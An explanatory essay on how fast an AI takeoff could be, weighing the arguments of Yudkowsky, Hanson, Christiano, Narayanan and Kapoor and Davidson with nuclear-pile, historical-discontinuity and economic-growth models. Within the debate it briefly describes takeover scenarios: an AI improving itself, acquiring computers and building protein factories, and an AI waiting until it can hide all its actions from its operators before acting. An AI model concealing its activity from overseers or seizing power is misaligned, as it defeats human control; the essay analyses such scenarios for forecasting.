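Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and signals travel along them at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky infers that thinking could physically run at least a million times faster than it does in humans. A mind that fast would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He expects extra speed to help more than extra researchers, because many discoveries have to be made one after another. For example, doubling the number of researchers at Intel wouldn't produce new generations of chips twice as fast.

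However, faster thinking only shortens the part of the work that consists of thinking. Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited by telescope time. He also points out that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which nobody would allow if equipment were the bottleneck. He is right about researchers at today's speed, but if they were a million times faster, those in nearly every laboratory would be waiting for equipment.

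Hanson relies most on the fact that software can be copied. Training a human expert takes decades, but anyone with a spare computer can run another copy of an expert program. If the workers were Hanson's brain emulations, the economy could turn computers into skilled labour almost immediately. Any firm that could pay for the hardware could do this, so copying by itself suggests that the whole economy would grow fast without one project getting far ahead.

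Yudkowsky thinks this misses the most important changes. Given a fixed amount of computing power, he expects faster or larger minds to outperform more numerous ones, and better-designed minds to outperform both. No number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of a human. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that every model leaves something out, and that he didn't consider the factors missing from his formal model negligible. That is fair, but Yudkowsky's complaint is that the missing factors would all make growth faster, so Hanson's estimate is probably too slow.

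An AI with access to its own code could also improve the way it thinks, which no human researcher has been able to do. Computer chess suggests how much better software can achieve with the same hardware or less. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 and performed 2.4 billion. With that rating gap, the newer program would take about 95% of the points in a match, using a fifth of the computing power.

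Software changes also bring quick returns. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold after a year with one that returns 0.1% after an hour but allows immediate reinvestment. Compounded hourly, the second grows about 6,300-fold in a year. This is why he no longer expects faster chips to drive a takeoff. New chips require new factories, and an AI that could rewrite its software or rent existing computers would do that first. It is also why he expects the gains to be local, since an AI can change its own code without sharing the improvement.

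### Reinvestment as a chain reaction

To show how reinvestment can go from harmless to explosive, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started under a Chicago sports ground in December 1942. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, which releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. After *n* generations the number of neutrons is

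N = N₀ × kⁿ

The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows for as long as *k* is above 1. Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks and then slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. After each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off, until the last pull took *k* to 1.0006. The count then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

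At that value of *k*, a doubling takes ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155 generations, so the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. Generations lasted that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from fragments of the split atoms. Without these late neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the pile would still have needed 1,155 generations to double, but it would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times faster.

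For AI, *k* stands for the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence. Yudkowsky describes three cases:

- With *k* below 1, each improvement helps less with the next, and progress fizzles out. Even a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieves little, because people have already made the easy discoveries.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI does a growing share of the world's research, and economic growth gradually rises. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.
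- With *k* well above 1 and quick reinvestment, the first AI to pass the threshold improves its own software, obtains more computers, and is far ahead of everyone before it needs to build anything.

Yudkowsky himself says the comparison with neutrons is only a simplified starting point. If *k* and the length of each generation stay constant, growth is exponential. Growth is hyperbolic only if returns rise or generations get shorter, and an AI that made itself faster would shorten them. Waiting for factories or experiments has the same effect as the delayed neutrons in the pile. It can keep growth slow even when the total return is well above 1.

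Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody understands minds that well, and Yudkowsky hopes only to judge whether *k* is likely to be far above 1. He thinks it is, partly because evolution didn't need more and more time for each improvement to our ancestors' brains. He also cites psychological research showing that people make many systematic mistakes in their thinking, which suggests a lot of room for improvement but doesn't show that the improvements are easy to find. Even in his typical scenario, getting from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take "months or years, or days or seconds".

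### Causal pictures of a gradual takeoff

Other people reason from the same features and get a gradual takeoff. Much depends on whether improvements stay where somebody made them. Yudkowsky set out two extreme cases, which differ in these ways among others:

| | One project gets far ahead | Many projects rise together |
|---|---|---|
| Trading improvements | AI designs are too different to share code | Designs are similar enough to share it cheaply |
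| Publication | Leading projects keep their methods secret | Projects publish their methods or sell them |
| Source of progress | Each AI mostly improves itself | Each AI mostly benefits from work done elsewhere |
| Small leads | Grow into an unbeatable advantage | Shrink as others copy the leader |

Yudkowsky leans toward the single project because he expects very high returns. If some trick turned an AI into a superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds. But he took the case for many projects more seriously after open-source chess programs improved quickly by sharing their methods.

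K. Eric Drexler developed another version of that case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He started from the fact that companies build AI systems to do particular jobs, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Developing AI consists of such jobs too. As developers automate more of them, AI helps improve AI, as Good predicted, but the improvement runs through many tools and teams, without any single machine having to rewrite itself. Drexler thought the result could still be very fast, so he was arguing more against one system getting far ahead than against speed.

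Arguments for a slower takeoff tend to focus on steps that faster thinking cannot speed up. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI has to learn many important jobs by doing them in the real world, where mistakes can have serious consequences, and that organisations change slowly. They expect the effects to take decades. AI research also has a bottleneck like Yudkowsky's queue for the telescope. Researchers need chips to train the models that test new methods, so a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting.

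These are all inside views. They differ from Yudkowsky's mainly in their estimates of how high the returns are, how easily improvements spread, and how long each round of improvement takes. A forecaster can learn that these quantities matter by picturing the machine, but cannot measure them that way.

### The fast picture in 2025 and 2026

I. J. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of thought. In 2013, Yudkowsky expected most of the progress to come from better algorithms, and found it hard to analyse an AI that already used a large share of the world's computing power. By 2025, AI meant very large models that developers trained on huge numbers of chips without understanding in much detail how the models worked.

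This changes how each feature affects takeoff. A trained model consists largely of billions of numbers that nobody knows how to edit by hand, so it cannot improve itself just by editing its own code. It can write the software for training its successor, but the training run may take months, which slows reinvestment. Copying has become far more important, because the chips used to train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it.

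The best-known fast scenario of this period, *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, relies on that. In it, a leading company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer in the spring of 2027. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers running at 30 times human speed, but the company's progress on algorithms becomes only four times as fast, because other parts of the research hold it back. The authors still expect superintelligence to follow within about a year, as better AI takes over those other parts.

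This version is closer to Hanson's view than the 2008 debate would suggest, because it starts with a large workforce of copies and an enormous stock of hardware rather than one clever program in a basement. It still resembles Yudkowsky's picture in other ways, since the research workforce belongs to one company and improves its own successors. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts too little time for slow trial and error, and recommends spreading data centres and the supply of chip components across democratic countries beforehand. That advice makes sense if whoever holds the hardware could get far ahead.

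### Hanson's objections

Hanson opened the 2008 debate by imagining a firm called UberTool, which would secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it could take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team make better tools. Six years later, the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation (recorded in Hanson and Yudkowsky) was that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

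The comparison baffled Yudkowsky. He attributed the difference partly to how quickly a competitor's output improves its own abilities. Engelbart's mouse didn't improve the brains of the people who designed it, whereas better AI software would improve the designer itself. This seems right, but Engelbart's plan would also have sounded like a strong feedback loop in 1962, which shows how easy it is to overestimate such a loop from a description of how it works.

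More generally, Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's concepts. Hanson relied mainly on ideas from growth economics, which many researchers had applied to many cases, while Yudkowsky relied on ideas about "optimization" that he had largely worked out himself. Because new theories are easy to invent, Hanson wanted people to test them on familiar problems before applying them to distant ones. Yudkowsky replied that the idea of an intelligence explosion came from Good and that other AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson answered that the existing descriptions were "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of growth economics. Five years later, Yudkowsky was still presenting the formal version as an open problem.

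Hanson grants in *Foom Debate, Again* that AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new factor in growth. But dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, and growth has sped up greatly and lastingly only three times. One more factor is therefore unlikely to set off an explosion unless there is good reason to think it unusually powerful. If there have been sixty such factors, the starting chance is about 5%, before we consider what self-redesign does.

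In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky argues that grouping human brains, farming, industry and AI as "singularities" already assumes most of Hanson's conclusion, because choosing sudden growth as the similarity that matters depends on a view about causes. He compares two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One relies on the fact that it has killed other people, and the other on what the poison does to his muscles and nerves. Hanson replied in the comments that his categories were not an arbitrary list of events, because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing them on systems that were similar in the relevant ways.

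An economy resembles a self-improving AI in that both increase their general abilities by accumulating knowledge. But the economies that economists have studied all relied on human brains that stayed much the same, so economists have had no chance to test their concepts on minds that improve themselves, which is the feature in dispute. Hanson's concepts have a much better record than Yudkowsky's, but mostly on questions that didn't involve such minds.

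Yudkowsky also complains of "reference class tennis", in which everybody picks a different class and won't change it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil picks the steady improvement of computers, Hanson picks farming and industry, and one online commenter picks beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky concedes that people also disagree about which causal model is obviously right, but he thinks those disputes are easier to make progress on because the two sides can check the proposed causes against evidence.

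Long chains of inference are a more serious problem for Yudkowsky. Hanson warns that people forget how quickly errors accumulate when they reason about details. In Yudkowsky's typical scenario, an AI starts improving itself, the gains don't level off, it finds enough computing power, it learns to predict how proteins fold, it uses proteins to build microscopic factories, and no rival catches up. If each of these six steps had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 26% chance. Yudkowsky replies that the basic idea is simple, that most of the complication comes from answering objections, and that an AI might find some other route to physical power. That last point helps, since it means the story doesn't depend on proteins. But a forecast of a fast takeoff by one project still depends on high returns, quick reinvestment and improvements that don't spread, while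 a forecast that AI will speed up research requires much weaker assumptions.

In 2008, Hanson put the chance of a single, suddenly dominant AI at under 1%, while Yudkowsky supposedly put it at 10% or more. This gap is smaller than it may look. Moving from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 10% (odds of 1 to 9) takes evidence that is eleven times as likely to turn up if such an AI is coming as it is if one isn't. Yudkowsky thought the causal argument was at least that strong. Hanson thought a clever person could produce a persuasive argument of this kind whether or not it was true, so hearing one should hardly change the odds.

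## The case for starting from how technologies usually develop

Hanson's growth series contains only three speed-ups, whereas the history of technology includes thousands of inventions, many with records of how well each version worked. A forecaster can use those records to check whether powerful technologies usually arrive in one leap or after a series of worse versions. Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff starts from that history, though it also depends on claims about AI.

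### Christiano's argument

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano reasons roughly as follows:

- Many people will be trying to build powerful AI.
- A slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the thing itself. It may be slower, less reliable or more expensive.
- A slightly worse AI would be almost as useful. The economy would grow nearly as fast with it, and an army would be nearly as strong.
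- Somebody will therefore build the slightly worse AI first, and it will transform the world before the better one exists.

Only the claim that worse versions are easier to build is based on history. Christiano thinks the historical record supports it well, and he names nuclear weapons as the best counterexample. He explains that they were unusual because splitting atoms releases vastly more energy than burning chemicals, a chain reaction doesn't work below a certain size, and the energy in a bomb matters a great deal in war.

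Two of the claims are specifically about AI: that many people will try to build it, and that a slightly worse version is nearly as useful. The second matters most, since a worse version that nobody can use won't change the world. Christiano argues that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed it, and collected six months of enormous profits. Yudkowsky doubts that investors have this much foresight, because financial markets reacted late to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property firm Evergrande.

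The argument so far gives the order of events but not the time between them. The worse version could come a year before the better one, or an hour before. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the length of this interval in an online chat, after Yudkowsky had gone through the essay passage by passage. Christiano bases his estimate on the current rate of progress. He estimates that once the output of AI systems in a field matches that of people, AI would take about a year to double its impact.

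A second conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, included Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Here Christiano asked how long a given AI would need to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help. His guess was that this time halves every year. Suppose today's AI would need 16 years. An AI built *t* years from now would need 16 × 2^(−t) years, so it would finish at

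t + 16 × 2^(−t)

Today's AI would finish in year 16, next year's in year 9, and the one after that in year 6. AIs built in years 3 and 4 would both finish in year 5, and later ones would finish later. The first AI to finish would take about 1.4 years (1/ln 2), regardless of the 16 years assumed at the start. An AI that could do it in two hours would not exist until year 16, long after a slower one had finished. So on Christiano's assumptions, takeoff lasts over a year.

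Cotra identified that Yudkowsky disagrees with Christiano about how the time an AI would need to get there alone will fall. That time is infinite for an AI that could never get there alone. Christiano expects it to fall from infinity to a large number and then shrink gradually, while Yudkowsky expects it to fall straight to a small number.

World output may not show which of them is right until very late, so Christiano also stated his view in terms of revenue in *paulfchristiano's shortform*. He expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in the years before growth becomes explosive. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so revenue on that scale would be easy to notice.

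### Hanson on the size of innovations

Christiano's argument would fail if the last step to powerful AI were a single large discovery. Hanson thinks such discoveries are rare. In a 2018 blog post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, he wrote that research clearly shows that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, and that computer science and AI had followed the same pattern. He acknowledged exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

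Hanson's benchmark is ordinary software. A large program, such as an airline's booking system, gets better because many programmers fix faults and add features over many years. Hanson sees AI as more software, and expects it to improve in the same way unless someone shows that it is different. He also suggested testing this with citations, which are a rough measure of a research paper's importance. Citations are spread among papers in much the same way in every field, with a few papers getting a great many. If AI research depended unusually heavily on big discoveries, its citations should be more concentrated than those in other fields.

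Progress made up of many small improvements looks smooth even if nobody plans it that way. If a program improves through about 1,000 changes of similar size each year, arriving at random, the yearly total typically varies by about 3% (1/√1,000). With only four such changes a year, it varies by about 50%. This smoothing works only if no improvement is much bigger than the rest, and Yudkowsky thinks AI has had some that were, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

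### Counting the jumps

Katja Grace and several other researchers tried to find out how common large leaps are. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015), expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from building heights to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

The researchers measured each jump as the number of years it would have taken at the old rate of progress, minus the years that had actually passed. Suppose a machine's output was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new design that produces 800 units would represent 100 years of progress in five years, which is a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years and classed those of 100 years or more as large. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the old trend. A jump might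 not qualify as robust if the record was short or noisy.

| Type of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| More than 10 years, and robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the first intercontinental missile.

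The clearest example is the atomic bomb. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. In 1945 nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the old rate of one doubling every 500 years, the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using more detailed records, estimates about 7,000 years.

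The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the trend researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But the sizes of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, fit a hyperbola better. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The same problem would arise with AI, because a steep rise that looks like a jump above an exponential trend may be in line with a hyperbolic one.

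The choice of measure also matters. Sixteen of the trends followed a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 11 of these had a jump of a century or more. Six followed something closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none of these had a jump that large. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and nobody built a bigger ship for four decades. Even nuclear weapons didn't clearly give more explosive power for the money at first, though AI Impacts call the evidence on cost weak. Six trends are not many, but the pattern supports Christiano, who predicts smooth progress in usefulness and accepts that other measures may jump.

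### From the count to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained such a leap, but this is not the chance that an ordinary technology will make one, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to qualify. Discover reported that they were offering between $50 and $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts therefore describes its figures as a loose upper bound. Some records covered only short periods, which could hide other jumps, but how the researchers chose the cases probably matters more.

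The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with leaps in mind, read about each one, and judged that 12 had made a big leap. He guessed that closer investigation would confirm a third of these as large and robust, leaving four technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. A commenter found that AI Impacts had investigated seven of Sempere's 12 plausible big leaps and confirmed three. At that rate, about five of the 12 would be confirmed, which is also 10% of the 50.

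This is the chance of a leap at any point in a technology's history, so the chance of one during the few years around human-level AI is much smaller. Sempere estimated that a technology that does leap has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. For AI, he raised his estimates to a 30% chance that it is this kind of technology and, if it is, a 2% chance of a leap each year, though he didn't claim to have a principled method. Together, these give about a 5% chance of a leap over ten years.

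Five per cent is probably too low for AI takeoff, because AI has many abilities and a leap in any important one might be enough. A program could improve smoothly at predicting text and suddenly become able to do scientific research. Sempere also warned that his rates might apply only while humans do the research. So the record supports a low starting estimate, perhaps 5% to 15%, for a century-sized leap in some ability that matters, and a higher one for smaller leaps. A forecaster who starts there needs strong but attainable evidence about AI to conclude that a leap is likely.

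### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions will come first. He denies that they must have a large effect. In his 2021 reply, he describes Christiano's essay as repeatedly relying on the intuition that an early version with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He considers this false for several reasons:

- A system that contains 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may have far less than 95% of the ability.
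- The world contains thresholds. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would wait, because they would catch it. One that could hide everything might act.
- Law and bureaucracy block many improvements. By 2021, researchers could design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time.
- Once an AI can improve itself, a small difference in ability may produce an enormous difference in results.

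Yudkowsky asks where the earlier company is that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and he asks the same about Bitcoin. These examples are weak because they mostly compare rivals, and a slightly worse online shop loses its customers to the better one. Christiano is describing a worse version that arrives before there is anything better to buy, such as the younger Amazon that had a tenth of the company's later market value.

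Flight is a better example. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further year by year, but they were no use for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace points out that if the Wright Flyer of 1903 had had enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. Although speed and range both improved gradually, the time needed to cross the ocean fell suddenly. Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI becomes good enough not to need human help.

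### The nuclear pile

An hour before Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction, Yudkowsky says, there was a pile of uranium and graphite that almost could. It was a precursor in every technical sense, but it produced hardly any power. When the multiplication factor *k* is below 1, each neutron eventually leads to a total of

1/(1 − k)

neutrons, counting itself, before the chain dies out. At *k* = 0.999 the total is 1,000, but at *k* = 1.001 the chain can keep growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky expects perhaps a month, or even an hour, between an AI that is mediocre at improving itself and one that is very good at it.

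Christiano answers that people are already improving AI, so it doesn't start from nothing. If human researchers double AI's abilities in a year, AI begins to take over the work when it can also double them in about a year, because it then contributes as much as they do. He doesn't see why AI would contribute almost nothing until it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He expects each doubling to take a year while people do the work, then six months, then three.

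The physics of the pile partly supports him. If a steady source adds neutrons while *k* is below the threshold of 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what the source alone would supply. Human research could be the equivalent of that source. Progress would then be twice as fast as with human research alone at *k* = 0.5, and ten times as fast at *k* = 0.9, both before the threshold. Fermi's team had this kind of warning, because the neutron count climbed as they added layers to the pile.

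How long that warning would last depends on how fast *k* rises. Getting from 0.5 to 1 might take ten years of ordinary research, or one afternoon if somebody finds the right idea. A forecaster can't use the reactor or the record of other inventions to predict which will happen.

The bomb also raises the question of how much of the world's effort can go into one project. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as roughly the limit of what is plausible, with somebody spending $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage. But the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of today's dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He thinks that waiting a few more years and spending as much again would have bought a big improvement in destructive power per dollar, though not an absurd one.

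### AlphaGo

Yudkowsky's main example from AI is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He says it added very little to earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

Christiano found that Go programs had gained about one "stone" a year since 1980. A stone is a unit of playing strength, which he took to be worth about 230 points on the Elo rating scale. The first published version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, so it roughly matched the trend.

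The later versions of AlphaGo were well ahead of the earlier trend. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so the system was 11 years ahead. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the extra computing power the program used when playing, and a bit more because programs that train against themselves tend to have inflated ratings. His first estimate had been five or six years, but he ended up at about ten, which he admitted was "just a lot bigger than 5".

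Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the stone as a unit after the jump because it made the jump look smaller. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. By AI Impacts' standard, a ten-year jump is about the smallest worth counting, but it is still a break in the trend that a smooth forecast would have missed.

Christiano thinks Go programs improved suddenly because hardly anyone had been trying before. Individual programmers had written most of the earlier programs, and then a large laboratory took over. He expects jumps wherever there has been little investment, but he expects the companies building the most powerful AI to have already spent vast sums and found the easy improvements. This is the difference between an innovation, which one small team can produce, and an industry, in which thousands of people make small improvements. The Wright Flyer was an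 innovation, but aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and by then an industry was building them.

Yudkowsky answers that the decisive technology might come from an obscure part of the field. AI companies could together be spending trillions of dollars while the approach that works has received less than $100 million, until somebody puts $1 billion into it. That seems possible even if the industry as a whole develops smoothly. Christiano thinks it unlikely, because people in a large industry usually notice a promising approach and invest in it before it overtakes the old one. But he said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent a total of $100 billion on research to spending $1 trillion in one year.

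### Chimps and humans

The strongest example on Yudkowsky's side is our own species. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of our effect on the world.

Christiano replies that evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, not for being useful, and a chimpanzee's ability to do science or build on other animals' discoveries made little difference to how many it left. An ability that nobody is optimising can improve very suddenly as a side effect. But AI companies want useful systems, so they will look for usefulness at every stage and get some of it early.

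One objection is that humans have done extremely well by evolution's standard, since we have taken over the planet. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano answered that evolution cannot select skills for their benefit to an animal's distant descendants, and that intelligence helps a group of people far more than it helps the one person who has slightly more of it.

He also put a limit on how much the example should change anyone's mind. Someone who had never heard of humans might give the explanation about evolution's aims a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, a sudden jump would happen even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. A jump is therefore at least 50% likely under the smooth theory and at most 100% likely under the jumpy one, so seeing a jump can at most double the odds in favour of the jumpy theory. Someone who began at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should end no higher than 33% (1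 to 2). But if the explanation had only a 10% chance to begin with, the odds could rise tenfold, and the same person could end up at 71%. Yudkowsky thinks explanations that explain away the few facts contradicting a theory often deserve a low prior probability.

He also replies more directly that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small number of genetic changes turned a brain suited to making hand axes and outwitting rivals into one that could eventually build a nuclear power station. Such a change is therefore possible, and AI developers might come across something similar. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect weaker useful systems first, but it doesn't rule out a small change that adds many abilities at once.

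*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in Christiano's answer. The first is that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for the ability to build up culture all along. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue whatever makes their systems more capable. The second seems much more likely to be true, but developers also have to recognise what to pursue. If a simple change would make AI far more general and nobody has thought of it, developers' desire for useful systems won't make its effects gradual.

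Brain size might settle part of this. Christiano guesses that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. Primate brains had been growing faster and faster, and chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever, so he finds it odd to put the crucial threshold between them and us. Yudkowsky objects that elephant brains are three or four times as heavy as ours. He argues that if size were enough, large dinosaurs should have benefited first, since a bigger brain would have been a relatively small burden for them. He infers that our ancestors had better neural algorithms, which made extra neurons worth having. Cotra points out that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons, and that evolution may not have favoured general intelligence very strongly.

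Yudkowsky agreed that if human intelligence came mostly from adding more of the same, AI would be less frightening. He had no calculation of how fast brains should have grown under either theory, so this part of the dispute rests on judgement.

A later reply is that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because they could pass on what they learned through language and teaching. In other species, as Pope describes it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, what an animal has learned is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. If passing on knowledge caused most of the jump in human abilities, AI is unlikely to repeat it, because developers already train their systems on a huge written record of what people have learned. This is probably the best explanation of why human abilities grew so quickly without much change in the brain. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's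 question of why only one species got culture that accumulates to this extent, and how small a change in the brain made it possible.

The two men struggled to turn any of this into a prediction for the next few years, though they did find a bet about AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) draws a different lesson from history, about what happens after an invention works. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products. The economy changes only when firms and their workers adopt the products and reorganise around them, though people often follow progress in methods most closely.

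Electricity is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came after they redesigned their buildings, machines and jobs around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

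Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. He expects regulation and slow-moving companies to stop early AI from doing much for economic growth. For example, he says that cars that can drive themselves in 99% of situations could bring large gains in new cities where they were the only cars on the road, but that nobody can build new cities any more. He concludes that growth will look ordinary until an AI is powerful enough not to need anyone's permission. The slow spread of past technologies is therefore compatible with a very sudden takeoff, provided AI's abilities keep rising in the meantime.

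Christiano and Cotra disagree with both conclusions. In their conversation with Yudkowsky, they pointed to industries that are less regulated and don't deal directly with the public, such as chipmaking, data centres, robots, solar panels and shipping. These industries also make more AI possible. Christiano guesses that computer hardware and software, with the research behind them, will make up 10% to 20% of the economy by the time AI takes over its own improvement.

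The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could speed up AI research even if very few organizations adopt it. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, retrain its staff and protect its patients before it can rely on a new system, but an AI company can give its newest model to its own programmers on the day it works. If that model speeds up the research, the next one arrives sooner, however slowly hospitals and factories adopt it. The history of electricity is good evidence about how long the rest of the economy will take to change, but weak evidence about how fast abilities could grow inside a company that uses its own models for research.

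Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that AI has to learn many jobs by doing them. This argument is persuasive for medicine or law, where it may take months to find out whether a decision was right, but much less persuasive for programming, where a computer can test most of the work within seconds.

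## Models that put measured quantities into a causal account

Yudkowsky could only guess how high the multiplication factor would be when AI improves AI. Several economists and forecasters have since tried to estimate it by combining a causal model of AI research with historical data. They look at how much software improved as laboratories put more effort into research, then work out what would happen if AI systems did that research.

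### The research-feedback equation

Let *A* be the level of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, a company can get the same result from half as many chips. Let *R* be research effort, such as the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation of this kind in 1995 for innovation in general. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help, and is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* slows the same researchers by about 30%.

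While people do the research, software can improve at a steady rate only if research effort grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems. That happens when

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

so software grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*, or how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. A forecaster can estimate it by dividing one growth rate by the other, without knowing λ or β separately.

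Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *R* therefore grows in proportion to *A*, and

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. Growth is then hyperbolic, with an exponent of λ − β.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, so the next doubling takes 0.93 times as long. If we swap the two values, *r* is 0.83 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before. The difference builds up slowly. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. They take 7.5 times as long as the first doubling when *r* is 1.2, and 13.9 times as long when *r* is 0.83.

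The size of the AI workforce may matter more than *r* at first. Suppose software doubles once a year with human researchers, so a thousandfold improvement takes ten years. If AI then multiplies research effort by ten, the next doubling takes three months in the accelerating case and just under four months in the decelerating case. A thousandfold improvement takes 1.9 years in the accelerating case and 4.4 years in the decelerating case. So if *r* is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating, but it can still be much faster than before for several years.

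### Davidson's distance and speed

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy puts equations like these into a model of the whole economy. It mainly covers an earlier period than the one above, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means automation would be profitable and organisations could make the changes within a year if they prioritised it. Roughly half of world output pays for labour, so automating 20% of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

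Davidson treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. He measures the distance in effective compute:

effective compute = software level × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess is that training an AI for all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one for 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then estimates the speed in steps:

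- With no help from AI, rising investment and better technology would multiply effective compute by about three each year. Covering the 10,000-fold gap would take about 8 years.
- A more careful treatment of human investment, with more of the bottlenecks, lengthens this to about 12 years.
- Adding AI's own contribution to research shortens it to about 5 years.
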